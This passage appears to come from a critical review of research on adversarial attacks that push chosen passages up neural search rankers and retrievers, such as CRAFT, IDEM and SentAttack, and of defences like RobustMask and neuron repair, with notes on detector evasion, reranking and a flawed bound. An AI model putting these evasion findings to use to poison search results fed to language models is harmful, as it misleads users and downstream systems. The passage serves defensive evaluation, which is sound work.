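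In the second test, Bigdeli and colleagues ran a query-word spam detector on 50 Easy-5 and 50 Hard-5 passages per method. They varied its threshold from 0.40 to 0.70 and left out higher values, which they expected to flag too many ordinary passages. The detector flagged CRAFT's passages about as often as the originals, IDEM's somewhat more often, and EMPRA's and AttChain's most often.

Neither detector was trained on examples of CRAFT. Bigdeli and colleagues suggest training a classifier on such examples but didn't test one. Earlier work by Chen and colleagues found that a classifier can be almost perfect at recognising an attack it was trained on and still miss a different one. CRAFT's results show that it passes general filters, but it might not pass one built to catch it.

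### What remains after the whole search

The tests of IDEM, EMPRA and CRAFT all leave out the first search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for IDEM and note that they tested only short passages.

Attacks on the retriever have the opposite gap, since the reranker must also rank a retrieved page highly. Few of SentAttack's texts ended near the top when Wei and colleagues reranked them. The last column of the table is the share of all targets that reached the retriever's top 100, multiplied by the share of those that the reranker then placed in the top ten.

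| Web documents | In the retriever's top 10 | In the retriever's top 100 | Of those, in the top 10 after reranking | Share of all targets in the final top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55.4% | 93.7% | 13.5% | 12.6% |
| Middle | 51.9% | 84.1% | 8.6% | 7.2% |
| Hard | 34.9% | 57.5% | 4.9% | 2.8% |

When success is measured on the final list instead of at the retrieval stage, the attack succeeds about a quarter as often on Easy documents and less than a tenth as often on Hard ones.

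Wei and colleagues conclude that the texts remain effective against the reranker. But if the reranker had ordered its list of 100 at random, 10% of them would have reached the top ten and their average rank would have been 50.5. Slightly more than 10% of the Easy documents reached the top ten, and their average rank was 63.5, which is worse than random. The pattern is the same for passages, where the list has 1,000 places. Of the Easy targets that were retrieved, 12.4% reached the top 100, and the average rank was 647.6. SentAttack doesn't try to fool the reranker, so an attack on both stages might do better.

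A retriever with a high attack success rate may therefore still be part of a fairly safe system, in which the reranker provides much of the protection. A system that sends the retriever's first ten results straight to a language model lacks that protection.

### Which attacks do defences face?

If a defence is tested only against weak attacks, success rates may be low because the attacks are weak. For example, PAT brings 0.1% of CRAFT's Hard-5 targets into the top ten, so any defence would look almost perfect against it on those targets.

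Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, defend a ranker by hiding words at random. The defence makes many copies of a document, masks a fixed share of the words in each, and averages the ranker's scores. An attacker who changed only a few words would find most of them hidden in most copies. Liu and colleagues tested it on Query+, PAT, PRADA and Collision_nat, a variant of the 2020 attack by Song and colleagues. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against a BERT ranker on TREC 2019, in the test for the top ten. (The caption calls these figures defence success rates, but the text treats them as attack success rates, and only that reading makes sense.)

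| Ranker | Query+ | Collision_nat | PAT | PRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.9% | 51.2% | 29.3% | 78.6% |
| 30% of words masked | 64.3% | 31.7% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
| 60% masked | 33.3% | 22.0% | 14.6% | 33.3% |
| 90% masked | 11.9% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 23.8% |

Query+ is a serious test of a defence because it beats most optimised attacks on cross-encoders. PAT usually fails even without a defence, so it isn't a serious test. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/41 or 1/42, which suggests about 42 test cases per attack. If so, PAT's drop from 29.3% to 9.8% is from 12 successes to 4. In the corresponding top-20 test, masking 90% of the words left PAT's success rate unchanged at 24.4%.

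Liu and colleagues didn't test the defence against IDEM, EMPRA or AttChain, which all add or change more text. They capped the edits at 5% of the text, about three words in an average MS MARCO passage of 58. With 90% of the words masked, six stay visible, and all three changed words are hidden in 72% of the copies. If an attacker adds a 20-word sentence, about the length of CRAFT's, the whole sentence is hidden in only 8% of the copies. The few added words left visible may not be enough to raise the score, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

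With the dense retriever BGE as the victim, masking 90% of the words cut every attack's success rate to zero. A ranker left with too little text to rank documents well would produce the same result. The paper doesn't show whether this happened to BGE, because its table of ranking quality on unattacked text includes the BERT ranker with 30% and 60% masking but no masked version of BGE.

*RobustMask* also offers a mathematical guarantee that should cover even untested attacks, as long as they change no more than a certain number of positions in the text. Inserting a single word at the start shifts all the later words, so almost every position changes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most attacks that insert text.

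The printed formula also seems to be wrong. It limits the rise in a document's score to $\alpha \cdot \beta \cdot \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the share of masks that leave at least one changed word visible, $\beta$ is the average score of the edited text under those masks, and $\alpha$ is one divided by the number of possible masks. For example, in a two-word text with one word masked at random, an attacker might change one word so that the score rises from 0 to 1 when that word is visible and stays at 0 otherwise. The average score then rises by 0.5, but the formula allows only 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 0.25. Leaving out $\alpha$ gives the correct limit. It is unclear whether the experiments used the printed version.

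*Stop Hardening Everything* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the ranker instead of masking the text. The method compares the network's internal activity on original and attacked documents, picks 128 neurons that react strongly to the attack in different ways, and adjusts them to respond the same way to both versions. This takes 500 attacked examples and 0.4 hours, compared with 15 hours for a defence that retrains the whole model.

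They tested it on two attacks, RL-MARA and FSAP, using each once as the known attack, which supplied the examples, and once as the unknown one. RL-MARA comes from the same research group and has no public code, so others can't easily repeat that part. FSAP normally generates a new page, but here it supplies edits to existing documents.

The defence lowered the ASR from at least 88% to between 36% and 48%, depending on the ranker, the queries and the attack. These figures may understate how well it works, because edits that merely shuffle the list could produce an ASR in this range. Mean reciprocal rank is consistent with this. For a BERT ranker on MS MARCO, RL-MARA lowered it to 30.2 without the defence but only to 36.5 with it, compared with 38.8 for the defended ranker on unattacked text. But that measure depends on where the relevant page ranks, and Liu and colleagues don't report how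 often the attacker's page reached the top ten.

They acknowledge that the chosen neurons may be specific to the attack that supplied the examples, and that an attacker could adapt to the repaired model. Neither defence paper tests an attacker who knows about the defence and optimises against it. CRAFT would suit such a test because its code is public and it can be trained using only a victim's rankings. A defender could retrain CRAFT on rankings from the protected model and measure how many targets still reach the top ten.
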